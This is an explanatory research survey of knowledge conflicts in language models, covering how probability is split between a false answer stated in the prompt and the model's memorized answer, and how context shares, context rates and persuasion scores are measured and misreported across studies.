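# How language models split probability between context and memory when the two conflict

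## The two answers and how their probabilities are measured

A knowledge conflict arises when a language model's prompt gives one answer to a question and its training supports another. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) introduced what has become the standard small example, the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A model that has learned the fact answers Warsaw if the first sentence is removed. When that sentence is included, the model may answer London, the context answer, or Warsaw, the memory answer. Yu and colleagues paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others to produce 62,992 prompts of this form.

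Warsaw comes from the model's parametric memory, meaning what the model can answer from its trained weights alone. (The weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model runs.) Which answer a user wants depends on the case. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model trained while Argentina held football's World Cup. If a prompt reports that Spain won the 2026 final, the model should go with the prompt. But a model that accepts every such correction will also accept false statements that an attacker plants in its input.

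Many experiments record only which of the two answers the model gives. Measuring how the model divided its probability between them gives more detail, because it can answer London whether it put nearly all the probability on London or split it almost evenly, with London slightly ahead.

### From scores to answers

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, the network first computes a raw score for each token, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

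P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word toy vocabulary, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

To produce text, a program picks one token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt always yields the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the leading word in the toy example would come up in 44% of draws. The temperature setting divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the leading word's probability to 59%, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 95%. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling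 becomes equivalent to greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding is convenient for experiments because it removes chance. It also throws away everything about the distribution except which token leads.

### Context share and log-odds

The context share of a prompt is the probability of the context answer divided by the combined probability of the two answers:

context share = P(context answer) / [P(context answer) + P(memory answer)]

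The log-odds express the same information on another scale, as the natural logarithm of P(context answer) / P(memory answer). They are positive when London is more probable and negative when Warsaw is. If each answer is a single token, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits, because both softmax fractions have the same denominator, which cancels in the division. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) gives the same identity in terms of training loss, where the gap between two tokens' losses equals the gap between their logits.

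The share is 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)), so log-odds of −2, 0, 2 and 4 correspond to shares of 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98.

A large change in log-odds can be a small change in share. Going from 0 to 2 in log-odds raises the share by 38 percentage points, but going from 4 to 6 raises it by less than two. So when a model is nearly certain on most prompts, shares hardly move even when log-odds do. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) measured shifts in log-odds in its experiments on moral judgments because the model gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1 in 59% of the examples. The share is the more natural scale for estimating how often a user will see London.

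Papers should also state the temperature, because dividing the logits by the temperature also divides the log-odds by it. A share of 0.88 at temperature 1 becomes 0.98 at temperature 0.5, though nothing inside the model has changed.

Neither measure reflects the two answers' combined probability. If London has probability 0.60 and Warsaw 0.20, the context share is 0.75. The share is also 0.75 if London has 0.006 and Warsaw 0.002, but the model will then almost certainly produce some other word. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) makes a similar point, that the logit gap between two improbable tokens can change a great deal while the model's prediction barely changes. Reports of a context share should therefore include the combined probability.

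### Checking that the model knows the fact

Suppose a prompt falsely states that Jane Smith wrote an obscure novel, and the model then names her as the author. The model may have learned a different answer in training and followed the prompt instead, or it may have learned nothing about the novel. Only the first case is a knowledge conflict. Asking the model the same question without the false statement distinguishes the two cases.

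Fouilhé and colleagues ran this baseline as part of a replication of the capitals experiment on 31 models. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters (both are families of openly released models in a range of sizes) named the right author for 0% of the books, so their near-total lack of memory answers under conflict is not evidence that they preferred the context. On capitals and official languages, models of 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% of the facts, so they could have given either answer.

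Knowledge also comes in degrees. In their replication, Fouilhé and colleagues removed the false statement and compared the true answer only with a random wrong one. Every model preferred the true answer at least half the time in every category, including categories where it could not produce the answer unaided. They interpret this as a trace of stored knowledge, but rates near 50% are weak evidence because choosing at random would also give 50%.

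Most studies filter their questions in advance, some more strictly than others. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) edited passages to change the answer, for instance by replacing Germany with Taiwan as the country the United States declared war on in 1917. It kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unedited passage. That is a weak test of memory, because the model could have read the answer in the passage. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) asked exam questions with no passage and kept a question only if each of its five models answered it correctly at least 80% of the time. Of 142 usable questions, 86 passed. Questions that pass such a strict filter concern facts the models recall reliably, so the results may not carry over to facts they recall less reliably.

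Papers also differ in what they count as the memory answer. Fouilhé and colleagues used the true capital. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) instead uses whatever the model answers when the conflicting statement is absent, whether or not that answer is true. This report uses the second definition because it fits the question better. Under this definition, if a model has wrongly learned that Kraków is the capital of Poland, its memory answer is Kraków.

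The bare question can yield more than a pass or a fail. A model that gives Warsaw 0.99 beforehand and one that gives it 0.40 may both end at a context share of 0.50, but the false statement has moved the first model much further. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, built a measure on this comparison. Their persuasion score sums, over all possible answers a,

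P(a with the statement) × ln [P(a with the statement) / P(a without it)]

and equals 0 when the statement leaves the distribution untouched. It covers every answer and not just two, which is an advantage over the context share. It has no direction, however: a statement that drives probability from Warsaw to Kraków can score as high as one that drives it to London. For the division between two named answers, the context share with and without the statement is easier to read.

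### Three patterns, and where each can occur

Researchers have looked for three patterns in these numbers. A bimodal split is a distribution with two separate peaks. In a flip, the more probable answer switches between memory and context when the prompt or the model changes. An intermediate split is a context share well away from both 0 and 1 on a single prompt.

"Bimodal" can apply at two levels, with nearly opposite meanings. The distribution over answers to one prompt has two peaks if London and Warsaw both hold a lot of probability, which is an intermediate split. The distribution of context shares across many prompts has two peaks if some questions cluster near 0 and others near 1, in which case hardly any single prompt shows an intermediate split. Statistical tests can help decide whether a set of shares has more than one peak. Identifying a flip requires a comparison, and the cleanest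 one is to repeat a question while strengthening the evidence for London step by step, to see whether the share climbs gradually or jumps.

Averaging the context share over questions hides these differences. For example, suppose that the two answers hold all the probability on two sets of 100 questions. In the first set, half the questions have a context share of 0.98 and half have 0.02, so the model is close to certain on every question. In the second, every question has a share of 0.50, so the model is evenly divided on each one. The mean share is 0.50 in both sets. If every share in the second set rose to 0.51, the mean would rise by only 0.01, but greedy decoding would pick the context answer on all 100 questions. The context rate, which is the fraction of prompts on which the model gives the context answer, would then be 100%.

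| Context shares of the 100 questions | Mean share | Context rate, greedy decoding | Chance that two samples of one question agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at 0.98, 50 at 0.02 | 0.50 | 50% | 96% |
| all at 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined (ties) | 50% |
| all at 0.51 | 0.51 | 100% | 50% |

A model can have a context rate of 100% while barely favoring the context, for example with a share of 0.51 on every question. Lowering every share to 0.49 would drop the rate to 0%, though the log-odds would change by only 0.08. A rate of 50% also doesn't show how strongly the model favors either answer on a single question. The model could be certain on every question, favoring the context on half of them and memory on the rest, or it could have shares of 0.51 on half and 0.49 on the others.

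Sampling one answer per question does little to distinguish the set divided between 0.98 and 0.02 from the set at 0.50, because each would give about 50 context answers. Sampling each question repeatedly separates the two sets, as the last column shows. If the probabilities are available, one can plot the 100 shares without sampling.

Averaging over questions can also mislead when the context supplies increasing evidence for its answer. If the model switches to that answer abruptly on every question, but at a different amount of evidence for each, the average probability of the context's answer still rises smoothly. A reader who sees only the average may conclude that the model shifts gradually on each question.

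### Probabilities and rates under one name

The two quantities are easy to confuse because the literature uses the same symbols for both. Fouilhé and colleagues first define P(memorized) as the probability that the model assigns to the true capital given the prompt. In their tables, P(mem) is the fraction of prompts on which the model favoured that capital. Under the first definition, a value of 0.30 means that Warsaw has 30% of the probability on one prompt. Under the second, it means that the model favoured the memory answer on 30% of the prompts, but it doesn't show how strongly the model favoured either answer on any one of them.

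Longpre and colleagues' memorization ratio is also easy to misread. It equals p_o / (p_o + p_s), where p_o is the fraction of prompts on which the model gives the original answer and p_s is the fraction on which it gives the substitute. The ratio is therefore a rate, though its formula looks just like one minus the context share.

Rates dominate partly because researchers get the probabilities by running a model whose weights are public. Fouilhé and colleagues say this limited which models they could study. Tests of commercial models usually rely on the replies instead. For example, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, queried five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, at temperature 0 and sorted each reply by the answer it contained. Evidence about context shares therefore comes mostly from smaller, open models.

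### Long answers, aliases and third answers

Warsaw and London are convenient because they are short and have few other names. Most answers are less tidy.

Many answers run over several tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* first gives a high probability to "Charles" and then, with "Charles" appended, to "Darwin". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, so longer answers tend to score lower. Some researchers correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens, but this can overcorrect. For example, a two-token answer with a probability of 0.5 at each step has a total probability of 0.25. The product favours a one-token answer with a probability of 0.30, while the average favours the two-token answer, at 0.5 per token. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports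 this effect in a test of verb agreement and describes averaging as too strong a correction. After the early stages of training, two-token singular verbs always had a higher average than one-token plurals.

Du and colleagues saved computation by scoring only the next token. This works if the two answers begin with different tokens. If the context answer were New York and the memory answer New Delhi, both could begin with the same token, and its probability would not distinguish between them.

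Some probability is also lost when an answer can be worded in several ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that "computer" and "PC" may name the same thing but split its probability, so a right answer can score lower than a wrong one with a single common name. The direct remedy is to add the probabilities of the different wordings. *Rule vs. Consequence* sums the probabilities of four tokens for each verdict before taking the log-odds. For the positive verdict, these are "Yes", "yes", "Acceptable" and "acceptable". This remedy is incomplete for names of people or firms, because nobody can list every variant.

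Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give a bound for that situation. If the probability left over from the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two, missing aliases cannot change which one leads. For example, if London has 0.55 and Warsaw has 0.35, 0.10 is left over. Even if all of it belonged to other names for Warsaw, Warsaw would reach only 0.45. The leftover probability also limits the error in the context share, which is 0.61 as measured but could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, depending on which answer the missing aliases belong to.

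Some replies match neither the context nor memory. Yu and colleagues describe their task as clean, with models naming one of the two cities at least 80% of the time. Yet for Pythia-1.4b, the model they studied most closely, they report the context answer on 26% of prompts and the memory answer on 43%, which leaves about 31% for everything else. The memorization ratio leaves out these other replies, so it comes to 62% even though the model gave the memory answer on fewer than half the prompts.

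For each kind of substitution, Longpre and colleagues sampled 40 replies that matched neither answer and examined them by hand. Where the false answer was another name of the same type, a fifth of the replies were one of the two answers in a different wording, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros, which strict string matching had missed. Nearly half (47.5%) were invented answers that appeared nowhere in the passage. One model, told that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", translated it as "the oiled bird". A conflict can evidently lead a model to give neither answer, and the context share doesn't measure this because it compares only those two.

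Comparing only the two answers' probabilities distorts the count of context answers more than the count of memory answers. Fouilhé and colleagues classified replies both by letting the model write up to ten tokens and searching them for either city, and by comparing the two cities' probabilities directly. The two methods agreed closely on how often the memory answer won (a correlation of about 0.98) but less well on the context answer (about 0.73), mainly because the written replies sometimes contained a third answer, which the direct comparison had to count as one of the two. Jeripity Venkata kept "neither" as a separate category and reran the analysis twice, counting those replies first as memory answers and then as context answers. The main result, that models are more likely to stick to their memorized answer when the subject is popular, held in both reruns.

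## How often the context answer wins, and what changes the rate

Published context rates range from well under half to nearly 100%, and two papers are often cited as the extremes. Longpre and colleagues (2021) concluded that question-answering models rely too heavily on memory. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models usually adopt the context answer if the passage supporting it reads well. According to Jeripity Venkata, models ignored the document about 47% of the time in the 2021 paper and followed it about 96% of the time in the 2023 paper.

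Longpre and colleagues found that models kept the memory answer on up to 20% of prompts built from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and on up to 75% of those built from NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) cites the same two figures. The 47% figure is a mistake. The closest number in Longpre and colleagues' paper is 47.5%, the share of hand-checked stray replies that were made up.

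The 96% figure has a narrow basis. Xie and colleagues show their results for a single false passage only in a chart. With two false passages, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 3.7% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, so it chose the context answer in 96.3% of the cases where it chose either answer. The seven other models' ratios ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning, the ratio reached 44.9% for Vicuna-7B, a small model.

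### Why the early rates disagreed

Xie and colleagues say models answer from memory in these tests because of how the passages were edited. Longpre's edits change only the name, so the surrounding details still point to the original answer. For example, when an edited passage stated that London is the capital of the USA and that the Washington Monument is one of its landmarks, ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C.

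To get more coherent passages, Xie and colleagues first had each model answer questions from memory and explain its answers. ChatGPT then wrote a new passage supporting a different answer to each question. One passage describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the French government's website as proof. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer, and the researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own explanation. The models tended to keep their memory answers when given edited passages but mostly switched when given the newly written ones.

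Coherence is probably not the whole explanation, because the models were also trained very differently. Longpre and colleagues used T5, an older text-generating model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the question sets themselves. Many test prompts repeated questions that T5 had been fine-tuned to answer with the original answer. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on these repeated questions and 1.5% on new questions whose answers never came up in fine-tuning. T5 also learned to answer without the passages when those in the fine-tuning data often lacked the answer. Adding edited passages to the fine-tuning data cut the ratio on the repeated questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Much of T5's tendency to give memorized answers in the 2021 results therefore came from fine-tuning and could be removed by training it differently.

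Kortukov and colleagues used real passages rather than invented ones. They collected questions that a model answered wrongly from memory, then gave it a passage containing the right answer. Across six question sets, including Natural Questions and NewsQA, three open models kept their wrong answers in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. These conflicts favored the context, since a model is likely to be less confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. Llama 2 7B switched to the right answer in 77% of cases on average, and in another 21% it changed its answer but still got the question wrong. Models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it also appeared in the passage.

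Xie and colleagues found a much larger effect of the same kind when they supplied passages for both sides. Given only two false passages, GPT-4 had a memorization ratio of 8.9% on PopQA. Adding one passage that supported its memory answer raised the ratio to 50.3%, even though the false passages still outnumbered it. The order of the passages also had a large effect on some models. With one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 33.3% when the passage supporting memory came first and 82.8% when it came last, while GPT-4's ratio barely changed. When the prompt contains both answers, a high memorization ratio no longer shows that the model ignored the context, because it may have taken the memory answer from the supporting passage.

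### Size, frequency and post-training

These papers used different models, questions and passages, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of any one of these. In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues gave the same prompts to 31 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, eleven of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and nine of Mistral's Ministral-3 models. Each model answered 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries, along with prompts on five other relations. The memory rate below is the fraction of prompts on which a model gave the true answer despite the false statement.

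| Relation | Prompts | Mean memory rate | Rank correlation of memory rate with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 47,299 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete and sport | 532 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book and author | 500 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company and headquarters | 500 | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company and founder | 203 | 7% | 0.81 |
| Country and official language | 193 | 58% | 0.43 |

Larger models gave more memory answers on every relation, partly because they have memorized more facts. When the prompt contained no false statement, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of the facts across the six relations and the largest recalled 53%. The two relations with the weakest correlations, capitals and official languages, are also the ones that most of the models recall well.

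Among Pythia models that can recall nearly all the capitals, the trend disappears. On 2,000 capital prompts, the false city was more probable than the true one 47% of the time for the model with 1.4 billion parameters, 29% at 2.8 billion, 54% at 6.9 billion and 51% at 12 billion. In the Qwen3 family, the correlation on capitals is 0.90 for the base models but only 0.14 for the models with further training. Size is therefore a poor predictor of which of two models will favor the context answer more often.

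The frequency of a fact in the training data has a clearer effect. Yu and colleagues had reported that models give the memory answer more often for countries that appear often in their training data. Most developers don't publish their training data, so Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how common each country's name is from a general list of word frequencies. They sorted the countries into ten groups by this estimate. Pythia-2.8b gave the memory answer on 18% of prompts about the rarest group and 80% of prompts about the most common. Of the 31 models, 17 showed a clear increase, which Fouilhé and colleagues defined as a correlation of at least 0.3 and a gap of at least five percentage points between the top and bottom groups.

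Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models may have been trained on so much text that they learned even rare countries well, or that the word list may be a poor proxy for the actual training data. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that its memory rate was below 3% in every group, which left almost no room for frequency to make a difference. This doesn't explain the result for the 14-billion-parameter base model, whose rates were between 21% and 32% and showed no upward trend as frequency increased.

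How common the false answer is also affects the rate, but the evidence conflicts on the direction. According to Fouilhé and colleagues' summary, Yu and colleagues found that a more common false city made the memory answer more likely. But Longpre and colleagues, who replaced people's names with names of varying popularity, found that a more popular substitute was more likely to win on questions close to the fine-tuning data. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the conflict remains unresolved.

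Post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into one that follows instructions or reasons at length, had large effects on the memory rate in both directions. On capitals, it lowered the rate of Qwen3 models by 10 points on average, while Ministral's instruction training raised it by 41 points and its reasoning training lowered it by 14. Some individual models changed even more. On book authors, post-training cut the memory rate of Qwen3-8B by 60 points and raised that of the instruction-trained Ministral-3 8B by 62. All the models received the same plain text, without the chat format that post-trained models normally see, and could reply with at most ten tokens. This makes the comparison fair, but the results may not describe how the post-trained models behave in ordinary use.

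### Small changes to the prompt

The wording of the question changed the rates more than any of these factors. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement fixed and followed it with one of five openings, including the usual "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", the bare "The capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-14B favoured the memory answer on 0% of 2,000 prompts with the question-and-answer wording, 71% with the bare continuation and 95% with "Of course". (The paper's abstract gives the largest swing as 80 points, but the body reports 95.) The rates for the older GPT-2 models changed by only 7 to 16 points. "Of course" usually introduces something everybody knows, which may be why it shifts models toward the widely known capital.

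The same model can give the context answer nearly 100% of the time under one wording of the prompt and only about 5% of the time under another, even when its knowledge and the false statement stay the same. A single rate therefore describes a model together with a prompt, and rankings of models by their reliance on memory mean little unless they hold across several wordings.

Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent false passage of about 120 tokens raised the context rate of all 31 models, by between 1 and 57 points with a median of 19. The Qwen3 base model with 8 billion parameters gained the most, going from 39% to 97%. The GPT-2 models gained the least, mostly because they already followed the single sentence about 90% of the time.

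This agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding about coherence, but a fluent passage is also longer. To test length alone, Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8b, this raised the context rate from 29% to 93%, but the rate was only 41% when the same text came before the false statement. Outside the Pythia family, the effect was inconsistent, and the inserted text lowered the context rate of one Ministral model by 39 points. Length alone therefore cannot explain why the fluent passage worked on every model.

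Repeating a false claim might raise the context rate. Stating "The capital of Poland is London" twice instead of once brought every Pythia model to a context rate between 85% and 97%. A passage that elaborates on a false claim is likely to repeat it, and none of the paper's conditions separates fluency from repetition. A fluent passage that names the false city only once would be a better test of fluency.

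A model can give the context answer without accepting the claim. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", which gives a model no reason to answer London. The smallest Pythia model still favoured the false city on 97% of prompts, one point more than without the negation. The largest model's rate fell from 51% to 9%. The small model was evidently repeating a city name it had just seen, regardless of the sentence's meaning. High context rates in small models may largely reflect this kind of copying.

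The scoring method also adds some uncertainty. Context rates from written replies agreed imperfectly with those from direct comparisons of probability. Inserting filler text weakened the agreement further because the models then gave more answers that matched neither the context nor memory.

### After the model has committed to an answer

Commercial chat models almost always follow a single false statement in the prompt. In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, divided into three equal groups by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. When the prompt contained only a false sentence followed by the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the context answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

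In another condition, the model's own earlier answer to the question appeared as its previous turn. The user then attributed the false sentence to a new source and repeated the question. The rate of context answers fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5, and most of the fall came from questions about popular subjects.

| Model | Lone sentence, obscure subjects | Lone sentence, popular subjects | After committing, obscure subjects | After committing, popular subjects |
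|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

(The paper's discussion of safety gives GPT-5.5's rate for popular subjects as 94.6%, but its own table shows that this is the rate for obscure ones.)

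Although DeepSeek's rates of giving the context answer were low, it kept its earlier answer from memory only about a fifth of the time. After committing to that answer, it gave the context answer 53.4% of the time overall, and another 25.5% of its replies matched neither answer.

To measure the effect of popularity, Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression to the replies that matched one of the two answers:

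ln[r / (1 − r)] = α + β × log(page views + 1)

Here r is the expected context rate for questions with that many page views, and β is the slope. The left side resembles the log-odds defined earlier, but r is a rate over many questions. The slopes ran from −0.38 to −0.50, so each one-unit increase in the logarithm lowers the odds of a context answer by between 31% and 40%. Claude's slope was −0.39. If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in page views multiplies the odds by about 0.41, which would lower a context rate of 95% to about 89%.

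The effect of a subject's popularity is least certain for Gemini, whose rate of giving the context answer differed by only 1.5 points between obscure and popular subjects. Gemini's effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis treated replies that matched neither answer as a third category. A second measure of popularity, the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry, did not help predict the replies once the statistical model included page views.

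Jeripity Venkata attributes the fall in context rates to commitment, meaning that the model's earlier answer makes its memory compete with the document. Some evidence for this comes from a weaker version of the experiment, in which GPT-5.5's context rate stayed at 98.2% when the model was told in a single message that it had given a certain answer before. But only the full conversation included the sentence "New source disagrees", which signals that the claim is in dispute. Part of the fall may come from this warning, and testing a conversation without it would help show whether it does.

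Llama 4 Maverick resisted false statements about popular subjects even when the statements appeared alone. Some were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

### Implausible documents and confident answers

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) systematically varied how plausible the false answer was. They generated 1,294 questions from drug references, Olympic records, news reports and Wikipedia articles, then altered the answer in each source text by different amounts. They multiplied most numerical answers by factors from 0.1 to 10. They distorted names to three degrees, so that Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

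The six models, all now several generations old, gave the false answers less often than Xie and colleagues' results would suggest. On questions that the model had answered correctly without a document, Claude Opus gave the context answer 31% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. The rates are probably lower than Xie and colleagues' in large part because many of the altered values were very far from the truth. The further an altered value was from the truth, the less often the models gave it. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of one drug was 20 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3 or 300.

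Longpre and colleagues had found a similar effect with answers of the wrong type. When they replaced a number or a date with a name, T5's memorization ratio was at least 83% on questions close to its fine-tuning data. Neither result requires the model to check the document against a stored answer. A model may treat a dose of 300 mg, or a person's name in place of a date, as implausible even if it hasn't stored the right answer.

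For the models with available token probabilities, Wu and colleagues also compared the context rate with the model's confidence in its original answer. They measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens when the model answered without the document, and sorted the questions into ten groups. The context rate fell as confidence rose for every type of question, with slopes between −0.1 and −0.45. Raising the original answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.9 would lower the context rate by about 7 points at the shallowest slope and 32 at the steepest.

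How strongly a model favours its own answer is more direct evidence about its memory than page views or word frequencies. But the modest slopes show that this confidence leaves much unexplained. Models often gave the context answer even when they were very confident in their own, and sometimes didn't give it when they were unsure.

The context rate also fell when Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one. On questions GPT-4o had originally answered correctly, the rate dropped from 58% to 38%. The starting rate is slightly lower here because this comparison used a separate run.

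### Persuasive contexts and susceptible questions

All these rates come from counting replies. Du and colleagues instead measured how far a context moves the whole distribution of answers. The previous section gave their persuasion score, which compares the distribution with and without a given statement. A second measure, the susceptibility score, averages this over many contexts for the same question:

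susceptibility = Σ_c P(c) × persuasion(c)

P(c) is the probability of context c. A question with a high score is one on which the model's answers depend heavily on what it has just read. The score has another form, which comes from information theory:

susceptibility = H(A) − H(A | C)

H(A) is the entropy of the answers, which measures how unpredictable they are to someone who doesn't know which context the model saw. H(A | C) is the average entropy once the context is known. The difference is how much information the context carries about the answer. The two forms are equal only if the "without" distribution in the persuasion score is the average over all the contexts, which can differ from the model's response to the bare question.

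Suppose half the prompts state that Poland's capital is London and half that it is Kraków. A model that always answers Warsaw has a susceptibility of 0, and one that always repeats the stated city has a susceptibility of ln 2, or about 0.69. If a third model gives Warsaw and the stated city a probability of 0.5 each on every prompt, its susceptibility is half of ln 2, or about 0.35. Under greedy decoding, the third model would give the same answers as one of the first two, depending on how the decoder broke the tie.

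Du and colleagues calculated the scores for six Pythia models on 122 kinds of question, using 50 real subjects, 50 invented ones and 600 contexts for each kind. For nearly every kind of question, contexts that mentioned the subject were more persuasive than contexts that didn't. Adding "Definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive mainly when the question called for a yes or no. It made little consistent difference with open questions, such as those asking for the name of a capital.

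Answers were less susceptible to context when the subject was familiar, in line with the results on popularity. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, answers about real subjects were significantly less susceptible than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question. Pythia's training data are public, so Du and colleagues could count how often each subject appeared close to its answer. These counts had a weak negative correlation with susceptibility (−0.23). Subjects that often appeared near their answers rarely had high susceptibility scores, but scores varied widely among subjects that seldom did.

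Persuasion scores measure how much a context shifts the model's probabilities, but not toward which answer, so a high score need not go with a context answer. Du and colleagues found that contexts that switched the model to their answer had statistically significantly higher scores than contexts that left its answer unchanged for 59% of open question types, but only 34% of yes-or-no types. A context can shift a lot of probability without changing which answer is most likely, so a factor that raises persuasion scores need not raise the rate of context answers.

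### What the rates leave out

The experiments largely agree that context answers are more common when a fact is obscure, when the model's initial confidence in it was low, and when the false claim is believable or repeated. But nearly all of them report the fraction of prompts on which one answer was more probable. As the earlier example with 100 questions showed, that fraction can be the same whether the model puts all its probability on one answer every time or splits it almost evenly.

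Pythia-2.8b's memory rate was 18% for one country and 80% for another, so the overall rate does not describe a typical question. Breaking the rates down by country helps only a little, because each country appeared with more than 200 different false cities, which makes the rate for a single country just as ambiguous.

Longpre and colleagues measured only whether the probability T5 gave its answer rose or fell when the passage was edited. On questions from the fine-tuning data, T5 was more confident in its answer to the original passage 74% of the time. Conflicts therefore tend to lower the model's confidence, but the result doesn't show whether it drops from 0.99 to 0.98 or to 0.50.

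The most direct evidence in these papers comes from an appendix by Xie and colleagues on Llama 2 7B. They took the probabilities of the memory answer, the false answer and "Uncertain", and rescaled them to add up to 1. Among 1,000 questions on which the model chose the false answer after reading only a false passage, that answer had a probability of at least 0.95 in 91.3% of cases. They also sampled 1,000 questions on which it chose the memory answer after reading two passages on each side. There, the memory answer had at least 0.95 in 96.3% of cases. (The paper's text confuses the two answers at this point, but the captions to its charts make the meaning clear.)

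So this model rarely split its probability close to evenly, at least when choosing from a short list of options. However, the two samples came from different conditions, and Xie and colleagues selected each sample by the answer the model gave, so the samples can't be combined into a distribution of context shares for a single kind of prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues could plot such a distribution without a new experiment. For each of their 31 models, they computed the probabilities of both cities on 2,000 capital prompts, under five wordings, but then kept only which city was more probable.

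## Bimodal splits and what they show

The two kinds of bimodal split require different evidence. To find two peaks in the answers to one question, researchers need many answers to that question or the probabilities themselves. Finding two groups of questions requires a context share for each of many questions. Researchers can more easily get this second finding wrong, because the shares can form two groups even when the questions themselves don't.

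### Two peaks in the answers to one question

Researchers often use entropy to summarise how divided a model is. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), for example, measures contradictions within a model's memory by semantic entropy, which captures how much the model's answers vary in meaning. But entropy doesn't show how many peaks a distribution has. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare two questions with three possible answers each. The answers have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 on one question, and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 on the other. The entropy is about 1.37 bits in both cases, though the first distribution has two leading answers and the second has one.

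KScope, their method, looks for the leading answers directly. It rewords a question in 20 ways and collects 100 answers at temperature 1, with the model reasoning briefly before each one. Four statistical tests then sort the question into one of five statuses:

1. If significantly more than half of the replies are invalid, for instance because the model refuses to answer, the status is "absent" knowledge.
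2. If the valid replies are compatible with random guessing among the options, the status is also "absent".
3. Otherwise, the method looks for a pair of answers that stand above the rest. With three options, it compares equal probabilities for all three with each arrangement in which two answers tie for first place.
4. It then tests whether one of the two remaining answers is significantly more frequent than the other. If so, the knowledge is "consistent", and if not, it is "conflicting". Each of these is "correct" or "wrong" depending on whether the right answer is among the leaders, which makes four more statuses.

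Suppose that, given three options, the model chooses Warsaw 48 times, London 44 times and Kraków 8 times. The tests rule out random guessing and eliminate Kraków, but the difference between 48 and 44 is not significant, so the status is "conflicting correct". If the counts are 60, 32 and 8 instead, Warsaw is significantly ahead in the last test, and the status becomes "consistent correct".

A question can therefore be "consistent" without the model being nearly certain of its answer. In the second case, the model still answers London about a third of the time, which would count as an intermediate split by this report's definition. Even when a high proportion of questions are consistent, many of them could have intermediate splits.

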